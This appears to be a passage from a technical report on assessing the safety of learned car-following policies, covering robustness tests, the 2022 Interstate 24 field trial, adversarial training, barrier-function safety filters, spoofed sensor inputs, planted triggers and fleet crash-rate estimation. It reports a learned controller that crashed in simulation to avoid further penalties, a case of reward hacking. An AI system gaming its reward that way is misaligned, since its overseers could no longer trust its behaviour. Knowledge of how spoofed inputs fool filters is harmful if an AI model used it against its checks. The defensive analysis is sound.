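**Changed driver parameters.** Published settings for the same driver model differ. Jang and colleagues' simulated humans keep a time gap of 1.24 seconds, compared with 1 second in the earlier parameter table. On the 230 m ring, that change alone lowers the settled speed from about 4.0 to 3.2 m/s. If a policy responds only to the two speeds and the gap, changing the time gap should affect how close ordinary traffic comes to the region but should not move the region itself, because the assessor sets the hostile leader's acceleration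 directly. If the region does move, the policy probably depends on something the assessor left out of the state.

A robustness test can also leave out the dangerous cases. Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to their simulation, with probabilities fitted to data from Interstate 24, but they let a car cut in only where the situation would be safe afterwards. Their test shows that much of the fuel saving remains when cars change lanes, but not what the policy does when a car cuts in too close.

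The vulnerable region may change when a policy is retrained with a new random seed. Lichtlé and colleagues trained each design with four to eight seeds because some training runs got stuck in poor solutions. Policies that share a design can behave quite differently, so a map of one policy is a reasonable first guess for a retrained one only if the region barely changes from seed to seed.

Changes to the design can matter even more. The first controller that Jang and colleagues trained learned to crash in simulation because crashing spared it further penalties. The second, with a different reward and two more inputs, still crashed. The third did not crash. It also received the leader's earlier speeds, and it had a longer time horizon and a reward that counted the fuel used by the cars behind.

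### From simulation to the car

Installing a controller in a vehicle changes it. For the 2022 field test near Nashville, Jang and colleagues converted their trained network to another file format and connected it to the car through several layers of software. They then compared the outputs of the original and converted networks on the same inputs. Any assessor can run this test before the car moves, and the inputs should include states near the edge of the region.

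The inputs can change too. The Nashville cars did not report their acceleration, so the software estimated it by averaging the last four changes in speed, taken 0.1 seconds apart. This estimate lags the true value by about 0.2 seconds, which matters most when the car has just started to brake.

The next step is a closed track, where a soft dummy vehicle can replace the leader. The assessor can test a few states from the map, starting with those that have a wide margin, and check whether the car brakes when and as hard as it did in simulation. A few dozen track runs can't map the region, but they can show whether the simulated brakes and delays are right.

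### The test on Interstate 24

The Nashville test shows how much a road test can establish. In it, the CIRCLES consortium drove 100 cars of three models in morning traffic from 14 to 18 November 2022. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cars covered 36,616 km in 1,022 hours. At most 58 cars in the traffic towards Nashville had experimental control switched on at once.

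The learned policy acted on the brakes only through several layers of control. The overview paper, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars and a controller in each car that took over the settings or commands of its cruise control. In the version Jang and colleagues deployed, the policy chose only a maximum speed and one of three following distances (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds). The manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead, accelerated and braked the car. The software also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

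These layers made the trial safer, but they also limit what we can conclude from it about a learned car-following policy. The deployed network received a signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 m, but not the leader's speed or the gap. Its lowest speed setting was 20 mph (8.9 m/s), so at 4.0 m/s and a gap of 2.4 m, the manufacturer's system would have controlled the response. The trial cannot confirm or refute a map made for a policy that commands acceleration directly.

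To measure the effect of the controlled cars on traffic, Jang and colleagues used recordings of a 4.2-mile stretch from 276 roadside cameras and compared traffic at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less and average fuel use was lower closer to a controlled car. This is consistent with smoother traffic, but the researchers could not observe the same mornings without the controlled cars.

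None of this measures how the cars behave in rare states. If a car in the fleet entered a given dangerous region once per 1,000 hours of driving on average, there would be a 36% chance of no visits in the whole week. The camera records also average only 18 seconds, because the system often loses a vehicle and picks it up again as a new one. A gradual ten-second approach to a dangerous state could easily be split between two records.

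The trial was more useful for finding faults that no simulation of the policy would contain. On Monday, the cruise control responded late to commands, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car came to a full stop. On Wednesday, the software treated some cars travelling away from Nashville as travelling towards it, and the planning server went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server answered slowly or not at all. An assessor should add such faults to the simulation and recompute the region, since a late or missing input can make a safe state dangerous.

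Interventions by safety rules are also worth recording, as a longer deployment on the same motorway shows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, used learned policies to set 67 electronic speed-limit signs. By April 2024 the system had made about 10 million decisions, and the policies had operated for up to 98% of the time without intervention from the safety rules. Speed-limit signs don't follow other cars, so the figure gives no information about gaps. But a car could keep the same kind of log, and each intervention would mark a state where the policy's own command was unacceptable.

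### Tests of commercial cruise control

Cruise-control tests come closer to measuring car-following. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) drove a 2015 electric car behind another vehicle and recorded its speed, the speed difference and the spacing in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They fitted one car-following model for the shortest distance setting and another for the longest. Both models were string unstable, meaning that some disturbances grow as they pass from one car to the next.

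*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) extended the tests to more vehicles and over 1,200 miles of driving. The researchers also checked the fitted model for the most common vehicle against a real platoon of seven identical cars following a leader that slowed down. The data are public. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that CIRCLES added information about traffic further ahead because standard cruise control does not achieve string stability on its own.

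String instability affects how cars reach dangerous states. As an illustration, if each car amplified a slowdown by 20%, a 1 m/s drop at the front would grow to 3.6 m/s after seven cars. The last car could face a closing speed that no single driver intended. However, Gunter and colleagues found that moderately long lines of string-unstable cars still damp some disturbances.

For an assessor, these tests are mainly useful for checking the vehicle model within the range of the data. The lead drivers followed planned speed profiles, and nobody can safely bring a test car close to a collision on a public road. A model that fits well at normal following distances may be wrong at half those distances, where the car may switch to emergency braking.

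Even a controller with a mathematical guarantee can fail this kind of check. In *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues fitted a car with a safety filter that was supposed to guarantee a minimum time gap to the leader. In 1.9 hours of data from live traffic, the car's radar recorded violations of that minimum. The proof applied to a model of the car, as does any region that an assessor computes. Their follow-up, *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (2025), collected another 1.17 hours of data in congested traffic. Tests this short can show that a guarantee fails, but finding no violations would be weak evidence of safety in rare states.

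### When to compute the region again

The map has to be redone after any change to the network's weights or inputs, the interval between its decisions, or the rules that can override it. Such changes are frequent. Nice and colleagues' fleet ran tens of software versions in five days, six of them on 50 or more cars.

Changes outside the software count too. New brakes or tyres, a heavier load and winter roads change how quickly the car can stop. A new route or a different mix of drivers may bring speeds and gaps that the original tests never covered. The assessor can detect this by comparing recent states in the driving log with those in the tests. Other warning signs are a near miss outside the mapped region, a safety rule that intervenes more often than before, and a growing difference between commanded and actual acceleration.

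If recomputing the full map after every minor update is impractical, the assessor can do a quick check by keeping 300 randomly drawn states from a narrow band around the edge, with the outcome of each, and rerunning them on the new version. If any outcome changes, the map is out of date. If none does, the assessor can be 95% confident that the update changed the outcome in no more than about 1% of that band, as long as nobody used those states to train or tune the new version. The check doesn't cover states far from the edge, where a planted trigger could be.

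## Making the policy safer inside the region

Once the assessor has a map they trust, engineers can make the policy safer in three ways. They can constrain its training to keep it out of the region, train it on the failures the search found, or leave it unchanged and add a safety filter, a separate component that overrides dangerous commands. All three methods are for accidental weaknesses, so a policy with a planted trigger needs replacing.

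### Constraining the training

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so a policy can trade a few collisions for more speed. Constrained training sets a limit ε on an expected cost C, such as the collision rate, and maximises the reward minus λ(C − ε). After each round, the training program updates the weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − ε))

Here α is a small step size. The weight grows when the cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Engineers therefore choose a cost limit instead of guessing how large a penalty to use.

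The limit applies to the crash rate averaged over all runs, so rare states have little effect on the average. A policy that always crashes in a region that only one run in 10,000 enters can still meet a limit of 1%. Some training runs therefore have to start inside the region.

Li and colleagues proposed constraining a controller so that traffic stays outside the region even if a hostile lead vehicle takes the worst possible actions, but they left this as future work. Every change to the policy also changes the region, so engineers would have to alternate between training the policy and recomputing the region, and this process is not guaranteed to converge.

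A fixed boundary based on physics avoids this problem. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) restricts the policy to accelerations that would still let the automated car stop at least a set distance behind its leader if both cars braked fully. For example, if the automated car is travelling at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s², they would stop 1.4 m apart. If the required distance is zero, a policy that acts every 0.1 seconds could accelerate at 3 m/s² for one step, while one that acts once a second would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² or more. This is close to Li and colleagues' proposal, although the boundary is based on what the brakes can do, not on what a particular policy does.

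### Training on the failures

The simplest version of the second remedy is to start training runs from states that led to crashes. Adversarial training goes further by training an opponent alongside the policy, so that new failures keep appearing as the policy fixes old ones.

Two related studies used this method for an unprotected left turn in SUMO. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls its version IGCARL. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls its version criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning, or CARRL. In both, the opponent slightly falsifies the policy's observations of the car's speed and heading and of the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. IGCARL's opponent may do this at every step of a run of up to 30 steps, while CARRL's may do it at no more than five steps. The opponent earns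 reward only for collisions, so it gains nothing by merely slowing the car.

Both methods also limit how much the policy's response can change when the observation is falsified. CARRL stores disturbed and undisturbed experience separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. Each run has only five disturbed steps, so undisturbed experience would otherwise far outnumber disturbed experience in training.

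The table compares collision rates with those of undefended soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The disturbance limit is the most the opponent may change any one input.

| Disturbance limit | SAC, Fan's tests | IGCARL | SAC, Wei's tests | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 4.0% | – | – |
| 0.03 | 64.6% | 25.5% | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 93.5% | 12.8% | 87.0% | 4.4% |
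| 0.07 | – | – | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| Average speed, undisturbed (m/s) | 13.11 | 12.57 | 12.81 | 10.98 |

Both methods prevent many collisions at the larger disturbances. In normal driving, IGCARL is 4% slower than SAC and CARRL is 14% slower, so some of CARRL's advantage may come from driving more slowly.

IGCARL crashes less often at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, although an opponent with the larger limit can do everything that one with the smaller limit can. The opponent at 0.05 was therefore probably not the strongest possible, and a stronger one might cause more crashes. At 0.01, IGCARL crashes more often than undefended SAC, but its results vary widely between training runs.

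The main figures in the two abstracts measure different things. IGCARL's 27.9% is the relative gain in success rate over the best earlier method, from 68.2% to 87.2%. CARRL's 22.66% is the drop in collision rate in percentage points, from 61.3% to 38.7%.

Training on too many failures can make a policy worse at ordinary driving. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with an earlier method, which applies disturbances continuously, crashed in 18.3% of undisturbed runs. They attribute this to too little undisturbed experience. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with the same method crashed in only 1.5% of such runs, so the effect depends heavily on how the training is done.

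### What disturbed observations leave untested

In both left-turn studies, the opponent changes what the policy observes while the other vehicles follow ordinary driver models. A hostile leader instead moves its car into a dangerous position while the policy's sensors read correctly. A policy can withstand small sensor errors and still accelerate at a true gap of 2.4 m. Limiting how much its response may change doesn't prevent this, because a policy that consistently accelerates at that gap satisfies the limit. These results are therefore evidence about sensor errors and tampering, but only weak evidence about the security-critical region.

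Two older studies model the threat more closely. In *ARC* (2021), the opponent drives the lead car and earns more reward the closer the car behind gets. Limits on the opponent's actions keep every collision preventable, so each crash is a mistake by the policy. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a braking assistant and a cruise controller in three ways: without an opponent, with a learned opponent, and with an opponent that searches for violations of a formal rule. For car-following, an assessor should ask for this kind of adversarial training, with a lead car that can use the full range of braking assumed in the map.

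### How a control barrier function works

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains that a safety filter needs a monitor that measures how close the car is to danger, a fallback action, and a rule for when to intervene. The braking rule that Lichtlé and colleagues added to their policy is a simple filter that switches abruptly from the policy's command to a fixed one. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the policy's command only as much as needed to keep the car safe.

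The barrier function h is zero or positive in states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, provided that an allowed command always exists.

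Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use h = gap − 0.3v, where v is the automated car's speed. A state is safe if the gap is at least the distance the car covers in 0.3 seconds. The gap changes at the leader's speed minus v, so for an acceleration u the condition becomes

u ≤ (v_leader − v + k × h) / 0.3

For a car travelling at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader travelling at 2.0 m/s, h is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 m. With k = 1 per second, their starting value before training adjusts it, the highest allowed acceleration is (−2.0 + 1.2)/0.3 = −2.67 m/s². The filter would therefore replace the +0.78 m/s² that Wang and colleagues' tampered copy commanded in a similar state with −2.67 m/s², but it would leave the original policy's command unchanged, because braking at 2.98 m/s² is already within the limit.

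Suppose the filter applies an acceleration of −2.67 m/s² for 0.1 seconds while the leader holds its speed. The automated car slows to 3.73 m/s, the gap shrinks to 2.21 m, and h falls to 1.09 m. The filter then recalculates the limit.

If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² instead and the policy keeps trying to accelerate, repeating this calculation every 0.1 seconds still prevents contact, with the car's braking peaking at about 5.8 m/s². But the filter then lets the car creep forward until, after three seconds, it is less than 10 cm from the stationary leader. This barrier has no minimum gap at standstill, so it needs one.

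The filter can also act too late. Suppose an automated car at 24 m/s approaches a leader travelling steadily at 4 m/s. With k = 1, the condition lets the car hold its speed until the gap shrinks to 27.2 m, when it must brake at 7.4 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², the crash is unavoidable before the filter intervenes. A smaller k would make the filter intervene earlier, but also more often in harmless traffic.

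To prevent such cases, Zhou, Yan and Yang add a second condition that keeps the closing speed below 0.3 seconds times the maximum braking, or 1.8 m/s if the car can brake at 6 m/s². A car already closing at 2.0 m/s exceeds this limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The second condition also relies on an estimate of the leader's acceleration from a fitted driver model, and a hostile driver might not behave as the model predicts.

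### The platoon study

Zhou, Yan and Yang simulated five vehicles in one lane, with a learned policy driving the third. Before each disturbance, the vehicles travelled at 15 m/s, 20 m apart. The filter was part of the network during training, so the policy could learn from the filter's corrections.

They plotted the safe region with and without the filter for two kinds of disturbance:

- **A vehicle ahead brakes.** The filter enlarged the safe region by almost 60%.
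- **The driver behind accelerates by mistake.** With the filter, the driver could keep accelerating for an average of 0.8 seconds longer before the situation became unsafe.

The axes of these plots are the strength and duration of the disturbance, so the 60% refers to combinations of those two quantities from one starting point. It doesn't mean the dangerous region of speeds and gaps shrank by the same amount.

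In one test, a vehicle ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. The learned policy hit the vehicle in front without the filter but not with it. A platoon of simulated human drivers with no learned policy also avoided the crash, so in this test the filter compensated for a weakness that learning had introduced.

The filter protects the driver behind by making the automated car accelerate towards its own leader. It strictly enforces the condition for the car's own gap, but can relax the conditions for the vehicles behind when they conflict with it. When the last vehicle accelerated, only the version that also learned how the surrounding drivers behave prevented a collision.

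### What has improved since 2024

*Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several automated cars and added a barrier against running red lights. Other work addresses weaknesses in the filter.

One weakness is that the filter's model of the car may be wrong. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested filters on eleven learned cruise-control policies and one IDM driver, without retraining the policies. They varied the car's mass, how strongly it responded to commands, and the slope of the road. A run counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds.

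| Filter | Safe runs out of 2,400 | Jerk, 95th percentile (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier with one model of the car | 74.4% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive margin, based on recent prediction errors | 94.3% | 3.24 |
| Barrier that must hold for eight models at once | 99.0% | 3.03 |

The paper's main proposal is the adaptive filter, but the eight-model barrier kept the required gap more often. In a separate timing test, the adaptive filter ran about 21% faster. No run with any of these filters ended in a collision, so the table shows how well each one keeps a following distance, not how many crashes it prevents. All the filters received exact speeds and gaps from the simulator.

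The other weakness is that there may be no allowed command. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve this with a filter that predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill, and uses the smallest clearance along the way as the barrier. Since braking to a standstill remains possible at the next step, there is always an allowed command. For the car approaching at 24 m/s, if both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the filter requires a gap of about 47 m instead of 27 m.

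The barrier also serves as a training reward that penalizes the policy well before a collision is close. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the protected policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. However, the guarantee holds only if all the automated vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes without delay, so it doesn't cover a hostile driver. In car-following, an engineer could instead assume that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than a stated limit, as RSS does.

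A third problem is recovering when the car is already outside the safe set. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested this with miniature cars on a real track. When a fast car joined a platoon from behind, distances temporarily fell below the safety threshold, and the filter then restored safe spacing. Recovery matters as much as prevention because a 2.4 m gap is outside the safe set of many filters.

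### When the filter's measurements are wrong

A filter that uses the same sensors as the policy can fail along with it. If the true gap is 2.4 m but the sensor reads 3.4 m, the barrier of Zhou, Yan and Yang gives an h of 2.2 m instead of 1.2 m. The highest allowed acceleration is then +0.67 m/s² instead of −2.67 m/s², so the filter allows the car to accelerate when it should force it to brake.

*Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Lohrasbi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, studies an attack of this general kind, which makes a learned cruise-control policy overestimate its safety and act overconfidently. Lohrasbi's defense is a barrier function that supervises throttle and brake together. It gently adjusts unsafe commands and adds a penalty during training so that the policy learns to issue commands that need fewer corrections. Policies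 first train in a simple simulator such as SUMO, then in a more realistic one called REVEAL.

Lohrasbi reports better safety under disturbances, falsified inputs and risky manoeuvres. The abstract gives no collision rates, and the full text is under a two-year embargo, so outsiders can't yet judge how large the improvement is. Anyone assessing such a filter should check whether it gets speed and distance from a source independent of the policy's inputs.

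### Side effects for other drivers

Harder braking helps the automated car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but makes it more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose a human driver follows the automated car at 4.0 m/s with a 5 m gap and can brake at 6 m/s². The human has about 1.6 seconds to react if the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², but 1.25 seconds if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, the same change in braking shortens the available reaction time by 2.5 seconds.

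Standard simulated drivers obscure this harm because they react instantly and keep long gaps. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) scripted a lead vehicle to brake in front of an IDM follower and found no contacts with the default driver. Producing realistic short gaps required varying the drivers from timid to aggressive.

Some interventions are also unnecessary. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a filter in 100 simulated junction encounters. The filter prevented all the collisions that had occurred without it (4 with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five), but it also intervened in some encounters that would have ended safely. Each unnecessary intervention exposes the driver behind to braking they have no reason to expect.

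The drawback of larger gaps depends on the road. On the 230 m ring, the spacing rule of 3 m plus 1.5 seconds would give one automated car a gap of about 8.7 m. The other cars would close up slightly, and traffic would slow from about 3.95 to 3.81 m/s. On a motorway at 30 m/s, the rule requires 48 m. A 5 m car that moves into the middle of that space leaves about 21 m on each side, less than half the required gap, and the filter may then brake hard to restore it. The platoon and cruise-control studies have no lane changes, so they don't show how often drivers would cut in.

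### Computing the region again

A remedy can also move the vulnerable states to other speeds and gaps. The barrier of Zhou, Yan and Yang, used with only its first condition, prevents the crash at 4.0 m/s but fails at 24 m/s. Its protection for the driver behind could also create a new weakness, because a tailgater can make the automated car move closer to the car ahead. Two speeds and one gap are not enough to describe that danger, since it also depends on the car behind.

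After each remedy, the assessor therefore needs a new map of the complete system:

1. Use the command that reaches the brakes, after any filter has changed it. If the filter has a memory, add that to the state. The adaptive filter of Zhou, Li and colleagues, for example, sets its margin from up to 100 earlier steps.
2. Count rear impacts as well as frontal ones, with at least one follower who keeps a short gap and reacts late.
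3. Rerun the old failures, then search again with a newly trained hostile neighbour. A retrained policy may have learned to handle only the old one.
4. Compare the two maps state by state, listing the states that left the region and those that entered it.

A remedy can shrink the region and still make the car crash more often, if it removes a large area that traffic rarely enters but adds a small one around normal following distances.

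## Judging the safety of a fleet

Two policies can have dangerous regions of the same size and very different crash records, because traffic may enter one region daily and the other almost never. To judge a fleet, an assessor therefore needs a crash rate as well as a map of the dangerous region. In ordinary traffic, that rate is the number of entries into the region per kilometre (the exposure) multiplied by the chance that an entry ends in a collision.

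### From a region to a crash rate

Take an example with invented numbers. Cars enter the region once per 100,000 km on average, and one entry in 1,000 ends in a collision:

collisions per km = (1 / 100,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 100,000,000

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day covers 600,000 km a day, so it would have one such collision about every 167 days. A single car would have one about every 1,370 years. The intervals would vary a lot, and the fleet would have an 11% chance of going a year without a collision. A collision-free first year is therefore weak evidence that the region is harmless.

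Published targets usually give rates per hour instead of per kilometre. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, write that matching the average German driver means staying below one accident per 100,000 hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives one death per 10 million hours as an indicative limit. If each car in the example takes 10 hours to drive its 200 km, the figures compare as follows.

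| | Rate | Frequency for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the example region | 1 per 5 million hours | Every 167 days |
| Accidents, average German driver | 1 per 100,000 hours | Every 3.3 days |
| Deaths, indicative EU limit | 1 per 10 million hours | Every 333 days |

The region would account for 2% of the accidents that the German figure allows. That figure covers every kind of accident, so fifty such regions would account for the whole allowance. To compare the region with the EU limit, the assessor also has to know how many of its collisions would kill someone. Hardly any would at a closing speed of 2 m/s, but far more could be fatal in a region at motorway speeds, so the impact speed should be reported with the rate.

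The collision chance has to be estimated from traffic in which neighbouring vehicles drive as people usually do. Li and colleagues' 99% success rate, for example, is the rate at which a hostile lead vehicle caused a collision. Using it here would predict about six collisions a day instead of one every 167 days.

The assessor also needs to define precisely what counts as an entry into the region. A car whose gap hovers around the region's edge might cross it ten times in one encounter. If the assessor counts every crossing as an entry but uses the collision chance per encounter, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too high.

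### When someone enters the region on purpose

The multiplication assumes that cars enter the region by chance. A hostile driver chooses when to bring a car there and then tries to cause a collision, so both factors change. Suppose one driver brings a fleet car into the region once a day and causes a collision half the time. The fleet then averages one collision every two days, about 83 times as often as before, although neither the policy nor the map has changed.

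Driving logs can't supply the missing number, which is how many people will try. It might be zero for years and then jump when someone publishes the weakness or wins an insurance claim. A security assessment should therefore report how often the worst permitted behaviour succeeds and how quickly the operator could respond. The expected number of collisions before a fix is

attempts per day × success rate × days until the fix

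With five attempts a day to cause a collision and a 50% success rate, 35 collisions would happen before a fix that takes 14 days. Shortening that time to two days would reduce the number to five.

An operator can respond quickly only if someone notices the pattern, but each crash on its own may look like an ordinary rear-end collision in which the automated car was at fault. Comparing the speeds and gaps that preceded crashes across the fleet makes a pattern easier to see, since several crashes within a week from nearly the same speed and gap would be an unlikely coincidence.

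### Estimating exposure from driving data

The best source is a log from the same policy version on the roads where the fleet will drive. The assessor checks every logged state against the map and counts the entries. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the count, so 100 entries give an error of about 10%. In the example, recording 100 entries takes 10 million km of driving. The full fleet drives that far in 17 days, but ten test cars would take nearly 14 years.

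Before launch, the assessor has to rely on recordings of other traffic. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads with junctions. They divided driving into eight conditions, according to whether a car was at a junction, going faster than 15 m/s, and braking at 2 m/s² or more, which they treated as the sign of a hazard. They then measured how cars moved between these conditions. Their model combines these measurements with a second part, which covers whether the automated system detects a hazard in time, detects it late or misses it. Simulating many hours of driving with this model gives an accident rate.

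For cars crossing a junction at speed without braking, the published rate of starting to brake while still in the junction and still above 15 m/s is 1,800 per hour. That rate is based only on how soon braking began in the cases where it did, which was after 2 seconds on average. The recordings contain only two such events in about 3.4 hours of driving in that condition, so the frequency was about 0.6 per hour. Using 1,800 as the exposure would overstate it by a factor of about 3,000. With only two events, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 2.1 per hour.

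Another drawback of human recordings is that an automated car keeps its own gaps. A policy that follows closely will enter a region of short gaps more often than the recorded drivers did. The assessor can partly correct for this by simulating the policy among neighbours whose behaviour is taken from the recordings.

Some analysts count how often cars come within smaller and smaller distances of the vulnerable region, then extrapolate to estimate how often they enter it. This is risky with a learned policy because it assumes the policy will keep responding in the same way as the gap shrinks. If the policy brakes at 3 m but accelerates at 2.4 m, analysts can't predict the acceleration from the trend above 3 m.

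Exposure also depends on which roads the fleet drives. Suppose all the entries in the example happen in dense city traffic, which makes up 10% of the fleet's distance. If the operator moves every car into the city, entries rise from 6 to 60 a day and the expected interval between collisions falls from 167 days to 17. Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024), in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles’ Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, warned that differences in road layout make safety findings from one place hard to apply in another.

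Once the fleet is running, simple indicators can supplement the count of entries. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on an American collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the car ahead indicated greater danger in the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. These indicators are useful for spotting a trend, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most individual alarms would be false.

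### Accelerated testing

Exposure alone doesn't determine the crash rate. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 collisions, which in the example means simulating 10 billion km of ordinary driving. Nearly all of that driving is uneventful, and accelerated testing skips the uneventful part.

The simplest shortcut is to start every run at the moment a car enters the region. If one entry in 1,000 leads to a collision, observing 100 collisions takes about 100,000 runs, or 278 hours of simulated driving at 10 seconds per run. The starting states should come from logged or simulated entries, because a uniform sample from the region would overrepresent states that traffic rarely reaches.

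Importance sampling further reduces the number of runs needed. If the assessor makes the neighbours' dangerous manoeuvres 50 times as common as in real traffic, about 5% of runs end in a collision, and 2,000 runs are enough. Each collision is then weighted by 1/50, so 100 collisions in 2,000 runs again give a rate of one in 1,000.

Shuo Feng and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to act dangerously at the few moments when it mattered, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the vehicles learned only from the rest. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

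More recent methods, such as the diffusion samplers used by Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) and Warner and colleagues (2026), learn to generate failures directly. The share of samples that crash gives a crash rate only if researchers weight each sample by how likely it is in real traffic, as Dietrich and colleagues do with importance sampling.

An accelerated test can produce a narrow error range around a wrong crash rate. If half of real collisions follow a late cut-in and the surrounding vehicles in the test never cut in, the estimate is half the true rate. The weights also depend on the driver model. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the model assumes, an estimated crash rate that depends on hard braking is half the true rate, and adding runs does not correct this.

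### One policy in every car

Cars with the same policy make the same mistake when given the same inputs, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes differ. A weakness found in one car therefore exists in every car with that policy.

This changes the risk even when the average stays the same. One fleet might average one collision a year from unrelated causes, while another runs a policy with a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 collisions a year. Both have an expected rate of one collision a year, but the second will most likely have none, and otherwise will have 100 a year. Several good years are therefore weak evidence of which policy the operator has.

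Robotaxi companies have already had faults of this kind. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed facing backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and the software mispredicted where it would go. The second car crashed too because it had the same software and met nearly the same situation. Waymo updated its cars and in February 2024 filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

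A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023 after its software incorrectly predicted how the bus would move, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's December 2025 recall, over cars that passed stopped school buses, covered more than 3,000 vehicles.

A low average crash rate can't rule out faults like these. In 2025 Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km), in which its cars had lower crash rates than human drivers. A fleet with the invented region would have a 40% chance of driving that far without a collision caused by it.

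A single update can repair a shared fault in every car or introduce a new one. Releasing it to a few cars first limits the damage but may not reveal a new fault. Suppose an update makes every entry into the region end in a collision, and the operator tries it on 30 of the 3,000 cars for a week. Those cars drive 42,000 km, and there is a 66% chance that none of them enters the region. If none does and the operator then releases the update to the whole fleet, there will be about six collisions on the first day. Running simulations from stored states around the region's edge would be quicker and much more likely to catch the change.

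### How many cars, and where they are

Fleet cars can also affect one another. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) simulated ten vehicles on a 300 m ring, some human-driven and the rest using adaptive cruise control. In one attack, the cruise control in the compromised cars received speeds and gaps that were several seconds out of date. The table also gives the average variation in each car's spacing over the same 30 seconds without an attack.

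| Cruise-control cars | Compromised cars | Spacing variation without attack, electric cars | Spacing variation without attack, combustion cars | Collision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 m | 0.74 m | No |
| 4 | 2, apart | 0.30 m | 2.33 m | No |
| 5 | 3, apart | 0.59 m | 3.12 m | No |
| 5 | 3, two of them adjacent | 1.10 m | 4.54 m | Yes |

In the last layout, cars collided at all three delays tested (6, 8 and 9 seconds). With the 6-second delay, combustion cars collided about 20 seconds into the attack and electric cars about 26 seconds into it.

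The team attributes the collisions to the adjacent compromised cars. That is plausible, because a car reacting to old information has no steady car to follow when the one ahead is doing the same. But the last layout also puts three cruise-control cars in a row, whereas the layout above it has a human driver between each pair. Spacing varied more in the last layout even without an attack. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adjacent compromised cars from that of adjacent cruise-control cars. The cars also followed a formula, the IDM, so a learned policy might respond differently.

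If adjacency does matter, risk grows faster than the fleet. In a line of 1,000 vehicles in random order, a fleet that makes up 5% of traffic has about 2.5 pairs in which one of its cars directly follows another. At 20% it has about 40, which is sixteen times as many pairs from four times as many cars. Robotaxis also gather at depots and popular pick-up points, which produces more pairs than random order would. A region map made with one automated car among human drivers does not cover these encounters, so the assessor should add a map in which the leader runs the same policy.

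### The UN rules of June 2026

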